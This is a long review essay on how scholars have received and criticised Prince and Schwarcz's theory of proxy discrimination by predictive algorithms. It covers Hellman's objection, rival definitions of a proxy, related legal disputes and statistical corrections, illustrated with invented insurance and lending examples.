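# How Scholars Have Received and Criticised Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz's Theory of Proxy Discrimination by AI

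## What Prince and Schwarcz argued, and who has used it

Proxy discrimination is the use of a neutral-looking fact about people, such as where they live, as a stand-in for a trait that the law forbids decision-makers to use. The classic example is redlining. After mid-twentieth-century laws barred American banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them deliberately used location as a stand-in for it, refusing to serve neighbourhoods whose residents were mostly Black. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (*Iowa Law Review*, 2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argued that predictive software can produce the same result without anyone involved intending or even noticing it. They thought this was almost certain to happen wherever the law bans the use of a trait that helps to predict the outcome.

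Prince taught law at the University of Iowa and Schwarcz at the University of Minnesota, and both had written on insurance, where the problem is most serious. Insurers set prices by predicting claims, but some states forbid them to use a customer's sex or history of being abused by a partner, both of which help predict claims.

American law prohibits two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex or genetic information that the law bars a decision-maker from using. *Disparate impact* means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the trait, and a claimant need not prove intent. A firm can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose and meets a business necessity, but the firm still loses if a less discriminatory rule would have served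 that purpose.

Redlining is disparate treatment because the firm picks the proxy in order to target a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz classed unintentional proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact, and they complained that most writing on AI and discrimination had missed what distinguishes it from other cases.

### The definition and the control test

Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination has two conditions. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm members of a protected group, and its usefulness to the decision-maker must derive "at least in part" from the fact that it does so. A bigoted lender meets the second condition because the lender intends the harm. An insurer with no such aim meets it when the protected trait predicts claims and the neutral variable predicts them because it correlates with the trait.

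Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns to make genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers, more available to African Americans. Its members are more likely to have a family connection to those cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. So the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information, even if none of its staff has heard of the group. Black applicants also pay more as a result. Yet they think the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, since membership would predict claims for reasons unrelated to race. The racial harm is real, but they would call it ordinary disparate impact because it is a by-product. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has since disputed their account of what makes a variable a proxy.

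An analyst can draw this line statistically by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the neutral variable still predicts the outcome. Once the model includes applicants' genetic predispositions, group membership should stop predicting claims. If the analyst adds race instead, membership should predict claims as well as before.

Many variables will fall between those two results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer's expected cost is 100 + 50*S* + 20*X*, where *S* is 1 for people with the protected trait and *X* is 1 for people with some neutral characteristic. Of the people with *X*, 80% also have *S*; of the people without it, 20% do. An insurer that cannot see *S* observes only two averages. People with *X* cost 100 + 40 + 20 = 160, and people without it cost 100 + 10 = 110. The best available model therefore gives *X* a weight of 50, the difference between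 the two averages. When the analyst adds *S*, the weight on *X* drops to 20. The other 30 came from *S*. It equals the effect of *S* (50) multiplied by the difference in how common *S* is between the two groups (0.8 − 0.2). Economists call this omitted variable bias.

| Customer | True expected cost | Price from the model blind to *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Has *S* and *X* | 170 | 160 |
| Has *S* only | 150 | 110 |
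| Has *X* only | 120 | 160 |
| Has neither | 100 | 110 |

On average, people with the trait pay 150 and everyone else pays 120, although the insurer never looked at *S*. *X* is still a proxy, even though it has some predictive power of its own, because the definition includes the words "at least in part". Suppose instead that *S* had no bearing on cost. The weight on *X* would be 20 with or without *S* in the model. The two groups' prices would still differ by 12 on average, because *X* is more common among people with the trait, but that gap would be disparate impact without proxy discrimination.

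The test also shows a weakness in the Facebook example. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer is not using a proxy for race, but they explicitly assume that variables such as income and access to health care explain any difference in life expectancy between Black applicants and others. The insurer's model would pass the control test only if it contained those variables. Later in the article, they write that the neutral factors behind racial gaps are often hard to measure, so race will probably continue to predict many outcomes. If that is true of mortality, membership in a mostly Black Facebook group would also get some of its predictive power from race, and using it would be proxy discrimination under their own definition.

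### Why "inevitable", and for which traits

Prince and Schwarcz's boldest claim is that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable", but they limit it to traits they label *directly predictive*, meaning that no neutral data available to the model capture the trait's predictive information more directly. In the formula for the borrowed weight, this means that *S* still has an effect after the model has taken account of everything else it contains. If that effect is zero, *X* gets no borrowed weight. Otherwise, training will load part of the effect onto whatever correlates with *S*, because it adjusts weights until the predictions fit past outcomes.

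A trait can be directly predictive because it causes the outcome. People whose *HTT* gene contains more than a threshold number of repeats will essentially always develop Huntington's disease, and people below the threshold never will. A model without access to the test result can use family history or visits to a support group's website as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz call this *causal* proxy discrimination, and the gene remains predictive however much neutral data the model has.

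In *opaque* proxy discrimination, the trait stands in for something that nobody yet understands or can measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men, in part because they drive more carefully, and care is hard to quantify. An insurer barred from using sex will end up with a model that uses proxies for it. Devices that record sudden stops and other driving habits measure care more directly than sex does, and as such data become more common, models may come to rely on them instead.

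*Indirect* proxy discrimination arises only because of a gap in the data. For example, if height matters for a job but the employer has no record of applicants' heights, a model barred from using sex may sort applicants by what they watch on Netflix, because viewing habits correlate with sex and sex correlates with height. If the model had applicants' heights, or a better guide to height such as recent clothing purchases, there would be no reason to use a proxy for sex. Prince and Schwarcz describe this kind as possible "but hardly inevitable".

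More data therefore tend to reduce indirect proxying by supplying the missing fact, but they make causal and opaque proxying more accurate by supplying better stand-ins. The category also depends on which data a firm holds. If driving data come onto the market and an insurer does not buy them, its proxying for sex continues but changes from opaque to indirect.

Real traits rarely fit one type. A life insurer's model may proxy for sex in all three ways at once, because women outlive men partly for biological reasons, partly because of differences in smoking and use of health care that an insurer could measure, and partly for social reasons that it could not. Prince and Schwarcz concede that it is immensely difficult, if not impossible, to tell in advance how likely a particular model is to discriminate by proxy, which weakens their claim that such discrimination is inevitable. The claim holds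 if a trait is directly predictive, but whether it is depends on the outcome, the firm and the data. The claim also leaves open how much proxying to expect. If 55% of people with *X* had the trait and 45% of people without it did, *X* would borrow 5 rather than 30. Their case rests on how predictive models work, not on experiments. Their closest field example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it used clues in résumés to favour men, which they suggest probably happened because a company culture favouring men had made male employees more productive.

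Prince and Schwarcz object to proxies even when they predict accurately, because the laws in question already ban accurate predictions. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 largely so that people would take genetic tests without fearing the consequences. If people suspect that joining a patients' group will raise their premiums, they will be afraid again, even if no insurer ever sees a test result. Other laws are meant to spread a cost across society, as the bans on pricing health cover by pre-existing conditions do, or to stop past discrimination from reproducing itself. In each case, a good enough proxy produces the outcome that the law was meant to prevent.

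### Why existing law fails, and five remedies

Legislators have long known that banning the use of a trait invites substitutes, and they have often banned the obvious substitutes too. GINA covers family medical history, participation in genetic research and visits to a genetic counsellor as well as test results. Some states stop insurers from using credit scores or postal codes. California and New York extended their definitions of race to include hair texture and hairstyles. Prince and Schwarcz accept that such rules work against a person who is looking for a way round the law, but they expect the rules to do little against a model trained on thousands of variables, because a model denied one set of proxies will use slightly less accurate ones. Several variables can also act as a proxy in combination. Location data, web browsing and shopping might together identify carriers of BRCA variants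 even though none of the three looks suspicious, so nobody can find the proxy by reading a list of inputs.

Disparate impact law also fails, because a firm can defend a practice as a business necessity, and a proxy of this kind is by definition useful for predicting something the firm may legitimately want to predict. A claimant would then have to identify a less discriminatory alternative that serves the firm equally well, and Prince and Schwarcz see no obvious way to do so against a model built to be the best available predictor. In many of the areas that worry them most, claimants cannot bring a disparate impact claim at all, since GINA expressly excludes such claims and state insurance laws generally do not provide for them.

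They propose five remedies:

- Reverse the default, so that firms may use only variables that the law has approved, as the Affordable Care Act does for health insurance premiums.
- Give models more data, so that they can measure the relevant factor itself instead of a proxy for it.
- Make firms disclose how their models affect protected groups, as American mortgage lenders already must.
- Require "ethical algorithms" that control for the protected trait, using a correction devised by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor.
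- Require a plausible causal story for the variables on which a model most heavily relies.

The first two options are mutually exclusive, and the other three can be added to either. Prince and Schwarcz rate the reversed default as one of the most effective options but also as perhaps the least likely to work, because it would disrupt so much. They also warn that extra data could simply help a model target the protected trait better.

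### Who has used the argument

State insurance legislators were among the theory's first audiences. In September 2020 NCOIL (2020), the National Council of Insurance Legislators, announced a special committee on race in underwriting to define "proxy discrimination", a phrase that had begun to appear in regulatory documents without a settled meaning. The same year Prince presented the two conditions, the inevitability claim and the five remedies to the council in a slide presentation, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*. Like the article, the slides tie "inevitable" to directly predictive traits, but they leave out "at least in part" and require only that the variable's predictive power "arises from" its correlation with the prohibited trait. Read strictly, that wording leaves unclear the status of a mixed variable such as the *X* above, which keeps 20 of its 50 after the control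 test.

The legislators also heard other definitions. At the December 2020 hearing of NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2020), the insurance lawyer Laura Foggan backed one drafted by the council's staff as a clarification of existing law, which Foggan believed already forbade insurers to use a proxy for the purpose of discriminating. A rule that depends on purpose covers redlining but misses nearly all of the unintentional discrimination that worried Prince and Schwarcz. Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate whose proposals on ethical algorithms Prince and Schwarcz cite, told the hearing that unintentional discrimination was the issue and defended the use of control variables to find it. Another witness, Dr Powell, replied that legislatures had ruled out race as a rating factor but not its correlates, and that removing the correlation from a pricing model makes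 it less accurate. Prince and Schwarcz would largely agree about accuracy, since they accept that any effective remedy will limit what firms can predict and regard this as an unavoidable consequence of having the ban.

Schwarcz (2021) returned to the subject, focusing on health, in *Health-Based Proxy Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Big Data*, an essay in a Houston journal of health law. Its listed subjects include GINA, the Affordable Care Act and the federal statutes on disability, pregnancy and age. The 2020 article had named all of these as laws that prohibit directly predictive discrimination.

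Law students and lawyers have used the article to name the problem and to find solutions. *Discrimination By Proxy* (2022), a post on the *Michigan Technology Law Review*'s blog, takes both the phenomenon and the remedies from Prince and Schwarcz, and describes the remedies as promising. But it uses their definition loosely. It describes AI systems that search big data for statistical proxies and so harm protected groups, in fields from car insurance to criminal justice, and this description is so general that it is hard to tell a proxy from an unlucky correlation.

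Researchers on insurance pricing have stayed closer to the statistical idea. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the control test, which it traces to Pope and Sydnor among others. The paper puts the protected trait back into a pricing regression and treats a shift in another variable's coefficient as direct evidence that the variable is a proxy. It proposes that insurers use the test to meet New York's requirement that they show their variables are not proxies for protected classes.

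Legal writing on proxies often requires less than Prince and Schwarcz's definition does. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), a study of European law, distinguishes a company that deliberately uses postal codes to hide ethnic discrimination from one whose use of them discriminates by accident. It places most accidental cases under indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and Prince and Schwarcz classify them the same way. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, departs further from their definition by relying on correlation alone. Fagan would have courts prefer, among equally accurate algorithms, the one whose variables have the least total "proxy power", and gives the example of a promotion algorithm that penalises paternity leave, which correlates with sex. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition,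 it would matter why leave predicts performance. If the employer's target is hours worked, leave measures it directly and would probably pass the control test, even if men and women take leave at very different rates.

The broadest use of the idea is in a machine learning paper that cites their article, Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. Sharma's test flags a variable as a proxy when any value or range of it raises the share of a protected group above a threshold, whether or not group membership helps to predict repayment. Sharma deliberately leaves prediction out because definitions that depend on the outcome being predicted, in Sharma's view, tie a variable's status to one prediction task and ignore its overall relationship to the group. Sharma also classes proxy discrimination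 as disparate treatment, whereas Prince and Schwarcz class only intentional proxy discrimination that way.

The two tests give different results on the invented figures above. People with the protected trait are four times as likely as others to have *X*, and Sharma uses a threshold of three times in one worked example, so Sharma's test flags *X*. It would flag *X* even if *S* had no effect on cost. In that case, the control test leaves the weight on *X* at 20 and finds no proxy. A lender following Sharma would adjust or drop a variable that Prince and Schwarcz would have left alone.

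## What makes a variable a proxy: Hellman's objection and rival definitions

Sharma's test and the control test can give different results for the same variable because they are based on different ideas of what a proxy is. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes the definition of a racial proxy as "far from obvious", and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several conflicting ones. Gabrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, distinguishes two problems. The practical problem, which was Prince and Schwarcz's main worry, is that a model denied one proxy will use another. The other, which she calls the "hard proxy problem", is to say what makes something a proxy.

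Deborah Hellman, who teaches law at the University of Virginia, has disputed Prince and Schwarcz's answer to the hard problem. She objected to their definition in *Defining Disparate Treatment* (2023), then restated the objection and offered an alternative in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), a draft for a New York University colloquium.

### Does the theory miss redlining?

Hellman's test case is *unintentional redlining*. A bank uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The training data have no racial labels and the algorithm has no access to an applicant's race, but it uses zip codes (American postal codes). As a result, the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman thinks zip code is plausibly a proxy for race here, but that Prince and Schwarcz cannot call it one. Even if the bank controlled for race, zip code would still predict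 repayment, because it also correlates with wealth and income.

Hellman's objection depends on a disputed reading of Prince and Schwarcz. She takes them to mean that a variable is a proxy when its predictive power derives *only* from its correlation with the protected trait, but their definition includes the words "at least in part". Some of their other wording does support her. When they introduce the control test, they expect membership in the Facebook group to "cease to be predictive" once the model includes genetic risk, which suggests that a proxy should lose all its power. Later they describe a proxy as useful to a firm "for precisely this reason", without adding "in part". The computer scientist Michael Carl Tschantz read them in much the same way. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022), a survey of competing definitions, treats their examples as ones in which the protected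 trait accounts for the whole link between the proxy and the target.

A footnote in Prince and Schwarcz's article, however, supports a partial reading, on which a variable can be a proxy only in part. There they quote Pope and Sydnor, who explain that if a model includes zip code but omits race, and race is predictive, zip code "will partially proxy" for it. Hellman's own example is nearly the same. The idea also predates both articles. Tschantz traces it to a Federal Trade Commission report on credit scores in car insurance, in which the Commission allowed that a variable might act as a proxy "in whole or in part". The partial reading is therefore the better one, although Prince and Schwarcz could have made it clearer.

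On that reading, zip code is a proxy for race if race would still help predict repayment given everything else in the bank's model. Whether zip code qualifies therefore depends on what other data the bank has. Suppose, with invented figures, that borrowers live in two districts of equal size. Black borrowers make up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Default depends only on income, with 15% of low-income borrowers defaulting and 5% of the rest. In the first district, 70% of Black borrowers and 50% of others have low incomes. In the second, the shares are 40% and 20%.

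| What the model includes | Extra predicted default rate for living in the first district | Gap between average predictions for Black and other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| District only | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| District and race | 3.0 points | 3.8 points |
| District and income | 0 | 3.8 points |

When an analyst adds race to the model, the district keeps 3.0 of its 4.2 points. The district is not a proxy on Hellman's reading of the theory, because it still predicts default, but it is one on the partial reading, because 1.2 of its points came from race. Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect proxy discrimination, since race predicts default here only because the bank has no record of incomes. If the bank adds income, neither district nor race predicts default any longer, and the district stops being a proxy.

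Yet the racial gap in predictions grows from 2.5 points to 3.8, because income predicts default more accurately than district does. So part of Hellman's objection holds even if we take Prince and Schwarcz's definition as worded. A bank can end proxy discrimination in their sense and leave Black borrowers worse off on average. And if race adds no predictive power to the bank's other data, zip code is not a proxy for race under their definition, however segregated the city is. They would class the remaining harm as ordinary disparate impact.

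A drawback of the partial reading is that it makes proxies very common, since a variable needs only some correlation with a protected trait that has some predictive power left over. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing", and shows that what they find depends heavily on which population they examine. A variable might have no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a firm sells a hiring tool worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation counts.

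The result of the control test can also depend on the method used to fit the model. Suppose two variables carry identical information about the target. Ridge regression, a common technique that penalises large weights, will give each a weight of 0.5 when the model includes both, but a weight of 1 when it includes only one. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever variable they start with is a proxy for the other. Only knowledge of the subject can settle which variable is the proxy. Tschantz finds no firm cutoff for proxy status and suspects that any precise definition will be either artificially narrow or so broad that it rules out almost all classification.

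If the law bans proxies, someone must decide how much of a variable's weight may come from its correlation with a protected trait. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps over time. But the Pope–Sydnor correction, one of Prince and Schwarcz's five remedies, needs no cutoff. In the example, it would remove the 1.2 points of the district's weight that come from its correlation with race and keep the other 3.0.

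### History, intention and correlation

An alternative definition, which Hellman proposed in 2023 and also criticised, counts a variable as a proxy if it correlates with the protected trait and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Zip code easily qualifies, because segregation is a large part of the reason it tracks race. Johnson defends a similar view, on which a variable is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group. The variable need not correlate with the trait today, and Johnson calls the usual focus on correlation "a red herring". Prince and Schwarcz's first condition, by contrast, requires that the variable disproportionately harm the group.

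Hellman objects that historical accounts fail in the Facebook group example. People with a genetic disease and their families would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them, so past injustice does not explain why membership correlates with genetic risk. But Hellman describes a support group for people with a particular disease, whereas Prince and Schwarcz's group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. If past discrimination caused the poor access, it may also explain who joins. A historical account could then make membership a proxy for race but not for genetic information, the opposite of what Prince and Schwarcz concluded.

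Under American constitutional law, the test is intention instead. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The military still barred women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as disparate treatment by sex only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not "in spite of" it. On this view, neither the Facebook group nor zip code is a proxy in the cases above, since nobody chose them to exclude anyone, and machine learning would involve almost no proxies.

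Prince and Schwarcz's definition would probably produce the same result in *Feeney*, but for a different reason. If the state wanted to reward military service, veteran status measured that service directly, so its usefulness did not come from its correlation with sex. A historical account would produce the opposite result, because the military's exclusion of women explains why so few of them were veterans.

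Computer scientists have mostly tried to define proxies without referring to history or intention. In 2017 Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed that a variable is a perfect proxy if it and the protected trait can each be worked out with certainty from the other. They also gave a looser version, based on how close a variable comes to this. On their account, a system *uses* a proxy only if changing the proxy's value can change the system's output.

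The two-way requirement leads to some odd results. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The room a customer uses is a proxy for sex, but their locker number is not, because it reveals their sex but can't be inferred from it. Datta and colleagues replied that a program could use the locker number to compute the room, and that the room would then be the proxy. Similarly, someone's race is little help in predicting which of thousands of zip codes they live in, but a model that sorted zip codes into mostly Black and mostly white ones would be creating something much closer to a proxy in Datta's sense.

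Definitions based only on correlation and use also leave out what the model is predicting. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle cell variant, used to predict sickle cell anaemia. The variant correlates with race, so these definitions could count the test as a proxy for race, even though it predicts the disease for reasons that have little to do with race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does not count it as a proxy, because adding race to the model would leave the test just as predictive.

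Tschantz classifies their view as "capacity induced" use, meaning that the model uses the variable *because* the variable can recreate the protected trait. An auditor could test for this by training the same algorithm on some data in which the variable tracks the trait and on other data in which it does not, then checking whether the algorithm stops using the variable when the link is absent. But there is no standard way to break the link, and different ways may give different answers.

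The main accounts divide as follows on the two cases.

| Account | Is the disease group a proxy for genetic risk? | Is zip code a proxy for race in unintentional redlining? |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz, as Hellman reads them | Yes | No |
| Prince and Schwarcz, "at least in part" | Yes | Yes, if race still predicts repayment given the bank's other data |
| Historical | Probably not | Yes |
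| Intentional | No | No |
| Two-way correlation | Weakly, since many people at risk will not have joined | Weakly for a single zip code, more strongly for a racial grouping of them |

### Hellman's own answer

People use the word "proxy" in all of these ways, and Hellman sees no criterion for deciding which account describes proxies correctly. Johnson offers one, which is to start from cases that feel morally dubious and look for the connection they share. Hellman replies that this method may reveal more about when people think a variable *should* be treated like the protected trait than about what a proxy is.

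Hellman thinks this is the question worth asking. In the sense that matters for law, calling a variable a proxy means that decision-makers who use it should face the same scrutiny as if they had used the protected trait itself. Their decision is not necessarily wrong, but it is much harder to justify. This is a larger consequence than Prince and Schwarcz describe, because Hellman would treat even unintentional proxy discrimination like disparate treatment instead of disparate impact.

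What counts as a proxy in this sense depends on the purpose of the rules in question. Hellman compares this to voting. If a club lets absent members appoint someone to vote for them, that person is their proxy, even if the two have nothing in common. If the club's president could appoint anyone to cast a member's vote, that person might be called a proxy under the rules, but members would have good reason to object, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice.

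Hellman argues that, for discrimination, what makes a variable a proxy depends on two disputed questions: what it means to treat someone worse *because of* a trait, and why the law protects some traits and not others. "Because of" may mean that the decision-maker took the trait as a reason, or only that the trait caused the decision. An employer who sincerely tries to ignore race but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified discriminates only in the causal sense. If the trait must be a reason, only deliberately chosen variables can be proxies. If it need only be a cause, all the accounts above remain possible, and the choice among them depends on the second question.

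Hellman takes the causal view and holds that traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A variable is therefore a proxy if the trait helps to cause the outcome through it and if using it expresses something similar to using the trait. Hellman applies this to three cases:

- An algorithm marks down job applicants who attended Wellesley or Smith, two women's colleges. Attendance is a proxy for sex, because people know these as women's colleges and excluding their graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women.
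- Zip code in unintentional redlining is plausibly a proxy for race, but the case is closer. What matters is that people still associate lending by neighbourhood with race. If everyone forgot the history of redlining, zip code could remain a proxy for Johnson but would lose most of its claim to be one for Hellman.
- A university prefers applicants whose parents did not graduate from college, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. First-generation status is not a proxy for race, even though the university chose it for its correlation with race, because preferring such students is much less likely to demean anyone.

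Hellman offers no way to measure what a variable expresses, and people who disagree about zip codes will probably disagree about what they express too. There is also a tension in the causal part of the theory, since Hellman says discrimination occurs when the decision-maker's *perception* of a trait changes how they treat someone, but the bank's algorithm never perceives race.

A more serious difficulty is that using the variables that most worried Prince and Schwarcz may express nothing. If an insurer's model picks out BRCA carriers from a mixture of location, browsing and shopping data, nobody will see the higher premium as an insult to carriers, because nobody will recognise the pattern. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole made a similar point in 1997. As Tschantz reports their argument, one reason to ban accurate discrimination is that openly using a trait reinforces hostile attitudes, which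 a hidden proxy does not do. Alexander and Cole hesitated to condemn proxies that stayed hidden, though they expected someone to discover them eventually. This approach would leave out much genetic discrimination, even though carriers pay the higher premium whether or not anyone understands why.

However, one can accept Hellman's framework without sharing Hellman's view of why traits are protected. If a law is meant to prevent certain outcomes, as Prince and Schwarcz hold, it should treat a variable like the protected trait when the variable brings about one of those outcomes, which gives a result close to their original definition. Hellman's argument therefore shows that the control test cannot establish by itself how the law should treat a variable, but not that Prince and Schwarcz chose the wrong test for the laws that concerned them most.

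### The dispute in practice

The choice of definition now affects university admissions as well as insurance. Hellman notes that on July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum for federal agencies with guidance for recipients of federal money. In it, Bondi warned that neutral criteria which "function as proxies for protected characteristics" are unlawful if an institution designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. Her examples were "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting.

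This definition depends on intent, but it is broader than the holding in *Feeney* because it covers attempts to help a group as well as attempts to exclude one. It also reverses Hellman's conclusions. Under the memorandum, a first-generation preference adopted to increase racial diversity would be unlawful, and a bank that redlined by accident would not be using a proxy.

The courts have not settled whether intention is enough. Hellman (2024), in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, opens with a Supreme Court exchange about admissions plans that seek both economic and racial diversity. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that much of the Court's doctrine treats "devising a proxy mechanism" to reach a forbidden result as another way to violate the Constitution. Opponents of racial preferences already use the term "proxy" broadly. Culver (2025), in *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened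 scrutiny*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, describes zip code and income as proxies for race that schools and governments adopted after the Court restricted affirmative action.

Prince and Schwarcz wrote before these disputes and about other laws, but their definition could support the memorandum's side. If a university values first-generation status partly because it changes the racial make-up of a class, and applicants of some races disproportionately lose places as a result, the preference meets both of their conditions.

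In insurance, a definition that requires intent, like the one Laura Foggan backed in 2020, would have the opposite political effect, because it would protect firms whose models find substitutes for race on their own.

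## Controlling for protected traits: does the statistical remedy work, and is it lawful?

A firm can try to stop its model from finding substitutes for race or genes by changing how it trains the model. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to do this and illustrated it with data from an American programme that uses predictions to direct unemployed people to job-search help. Prince and Schwarcz called the method "one promising approach" but thought it neglected, counting only 23 citations of the paper since 2011.

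### How the correction works

The analyst first trains the model with the protected trait included, so that other variables no longer pick up its effect. When the model makes predictions, the analyst enters the population average of the trait for everyone, so nobody's own status affects their price.

The invented insurer's expected costs are again 100 + 50*S* + 20*X*, and half its customers have the protected trait *S*. A model trained on both variables recovers the true weights. Setting *S* to 0.5 for everyone gives a price of 125 without *X* and 145 with it. Deleting *S* after training would give prices of 100 and 120, which average 110, while costs average 135.

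| Customer | Share of customers | True expected cost | Blind model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has *S* and *X* | 40% | 170 | 160 | 145 |
| Has *S* only | 10% | 150 | 110 | 125 |
| Has *X* only | 10% | 120 | 160 | 145 |
| Has neither | 40% | 100 | 110 | 125 |
| Average with *S* | | 166 | 150 | 141 |
| Average without *S* | | 104 | 120 | 129 |

The proxy effect is gone, because *X* now adds only the 20 it predicts by itself. The gap between the two groups' average prices falls from 30 to 12, and the remaining 12 is ordinary disparate impact.

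Prices also track costs less closely: the root mean square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, rises from 20 to 25. If a regulator banned *X* instead, everyone would pay 135 and the error would be about 32. This comparison illustrates Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method removes proxy effects while predicting better than a ban on contentious variables would.

The correction does not help everyone in the protected group. People who have *S* but not *X* pay 125 instead of 110, because the blind model had wrongly classed them as low-risk. People with neither pay 25 more than they cost to insure, and a competitor still using the blind model could offer them 110. If only one insurer adopted the correction, it would risk losing its cheapest customers, so the method probably needs a rule that binds the whole market.

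### Discrimination-free pricing

Actuaries have developed a very similar method. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows why a blind model uses proxies. The model's price for people with *X* averages the costs of people with and without *S*, weighted by how common *S* is among people with *X*. In the example, the weights are 80% and 20%, which gives 160. A "discrimination-free" price uses the same weights for people with and without *X*. With weights of 50% and 50%, it is 145, the same as the corrected price.

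The two methods can give different answers when the trait multiplies costs instead of adding to them. If *S* raises a cost of 100 by half, averaging the two possible prices, 100 and 150, gives 125, but entering 0.5 for *S* in the formula gives about 122. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledged that the procedure is more complicated outside ordinary linear regression. The weights also don't have to match the mix of the insurer's own customers. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls that mix the most natural choice but accepts that others can be justified, for example to make total premiums match total expected claims.

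Lindholm and colleagues also support Prince and Schwarcz's distinction between proxy discrimination and group disparity. They construct a portfolio in which expected claims depend on one neutral variable and the variability of claims depends on another. The protected trait correlates weakly with the first (0.1) and strongly with the second (0.9), but it adds no information about claims once both are known. An insurer that charges everyone their expected claims is therefore not using a proxy. Yet its prices fail three common tests of group fairness:

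- *Statistical parity* requires prices to be unrelated to the trait.
- *Equalised odds* requires prices to be unrelated to the trait among people with the same claims.
- *Predictive parity* requires claims to be unrelated to the trait among people charged the same price.

To meet statistical parity in this portfolio, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same. A competitor could keep using the first variable if it happened to be uncorrelated with the trait among that competitor's customers. Lindholm and colleagues find such a rule too restrictive. However, they call proxy discrimination "indirect discrimination", a term European law uses for disparate impact in general. Their example shows that proxy discrimination and disparate impact are different problems, but it cannot show that the law should ignore disparate impact.

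Tests that measure only association can miss the correction. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes presuming discrimination when the *mutual information* between a model's classifications and a protected trait, or how much knowing one reveals about the other, is too high. In the example, both the blind model and the corrected one sort customers into two price bands according to *X*. The mutual information between a customer's band and *S* is therefore the same before and after the correction, although the difference in price falls from 50 to 20.

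### How large are proxy effects?

There is little evidence on how much of this borrowing happens in practice, and the best-known studies concern credit scores in car insurance. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission ran a version of the control test, adding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to models of claims costs. It concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* treats the study as a precedent for a 2023 draft Colorado regulation that uses the same test to look for unfair discrimination.

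In 2017, before writing with Prince, Schwarcz also tested a proxy claim with Darcy Steeg Morris and Joshua Teitelbaum, examining whether one insurer's credit scores stood in for income. Prince and Schwarcz report that the scores did not disproportionately harm any income group and so could not be a proxy for income. Disproportionate harm is the first condition of their definition, so there was no need to ask where the scores' predictive power came from.

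Both studies give reason not to assume that a suspicious variable is a strong proxy. But they examined a single score, whereas Prince and Schwarcz were mainly worried about models that combine thousands of variables. Newer methods may suit such models better. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) notes that Lindholm and colleagues have since developed a variance-based measure of proxy discrimination that does not depend on the shift in a single weight.

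Any such measure requires data on the protected trait. Insurers often have no record of their customers' race, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines the effects of treating these estimates as actual race in a regression, and cites earlier research showing that estimated race can distort fairness assessments.

Even random errors in the insurer's record of *S* weaken the correction. Suppose the record is wrong for 10% of customers. Adding it to the model lowers the weight on *X* from 50 to about 34 rather than 20, which leaves almost half of the proxy effect in place. Real errors are unlikely to be random, since an estimate of race based partly on addresses will be least reliable for people who live where few others share their race.

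### Unstable models and biased records

The correction assumes that the model has accurately separated the contribution of *S* from that of *X*. The law professor Talia Gillis (2024) tested this assumption in *Orthogonalizing Inputs* ("orthogonalizing" means separating the part of each input that is unrelated to the protected trait). Gillis predicted loan defaults from American mortgage data and German credit data using a lasso, which penalises large weights as ridge regression does but also drops many variables entirely. The models varied in whether they kept the protected traits and how much weight they gave them. When Gillis set the traits to the same value for everyone, these differences led to meaningfully different predictions and group disparities.

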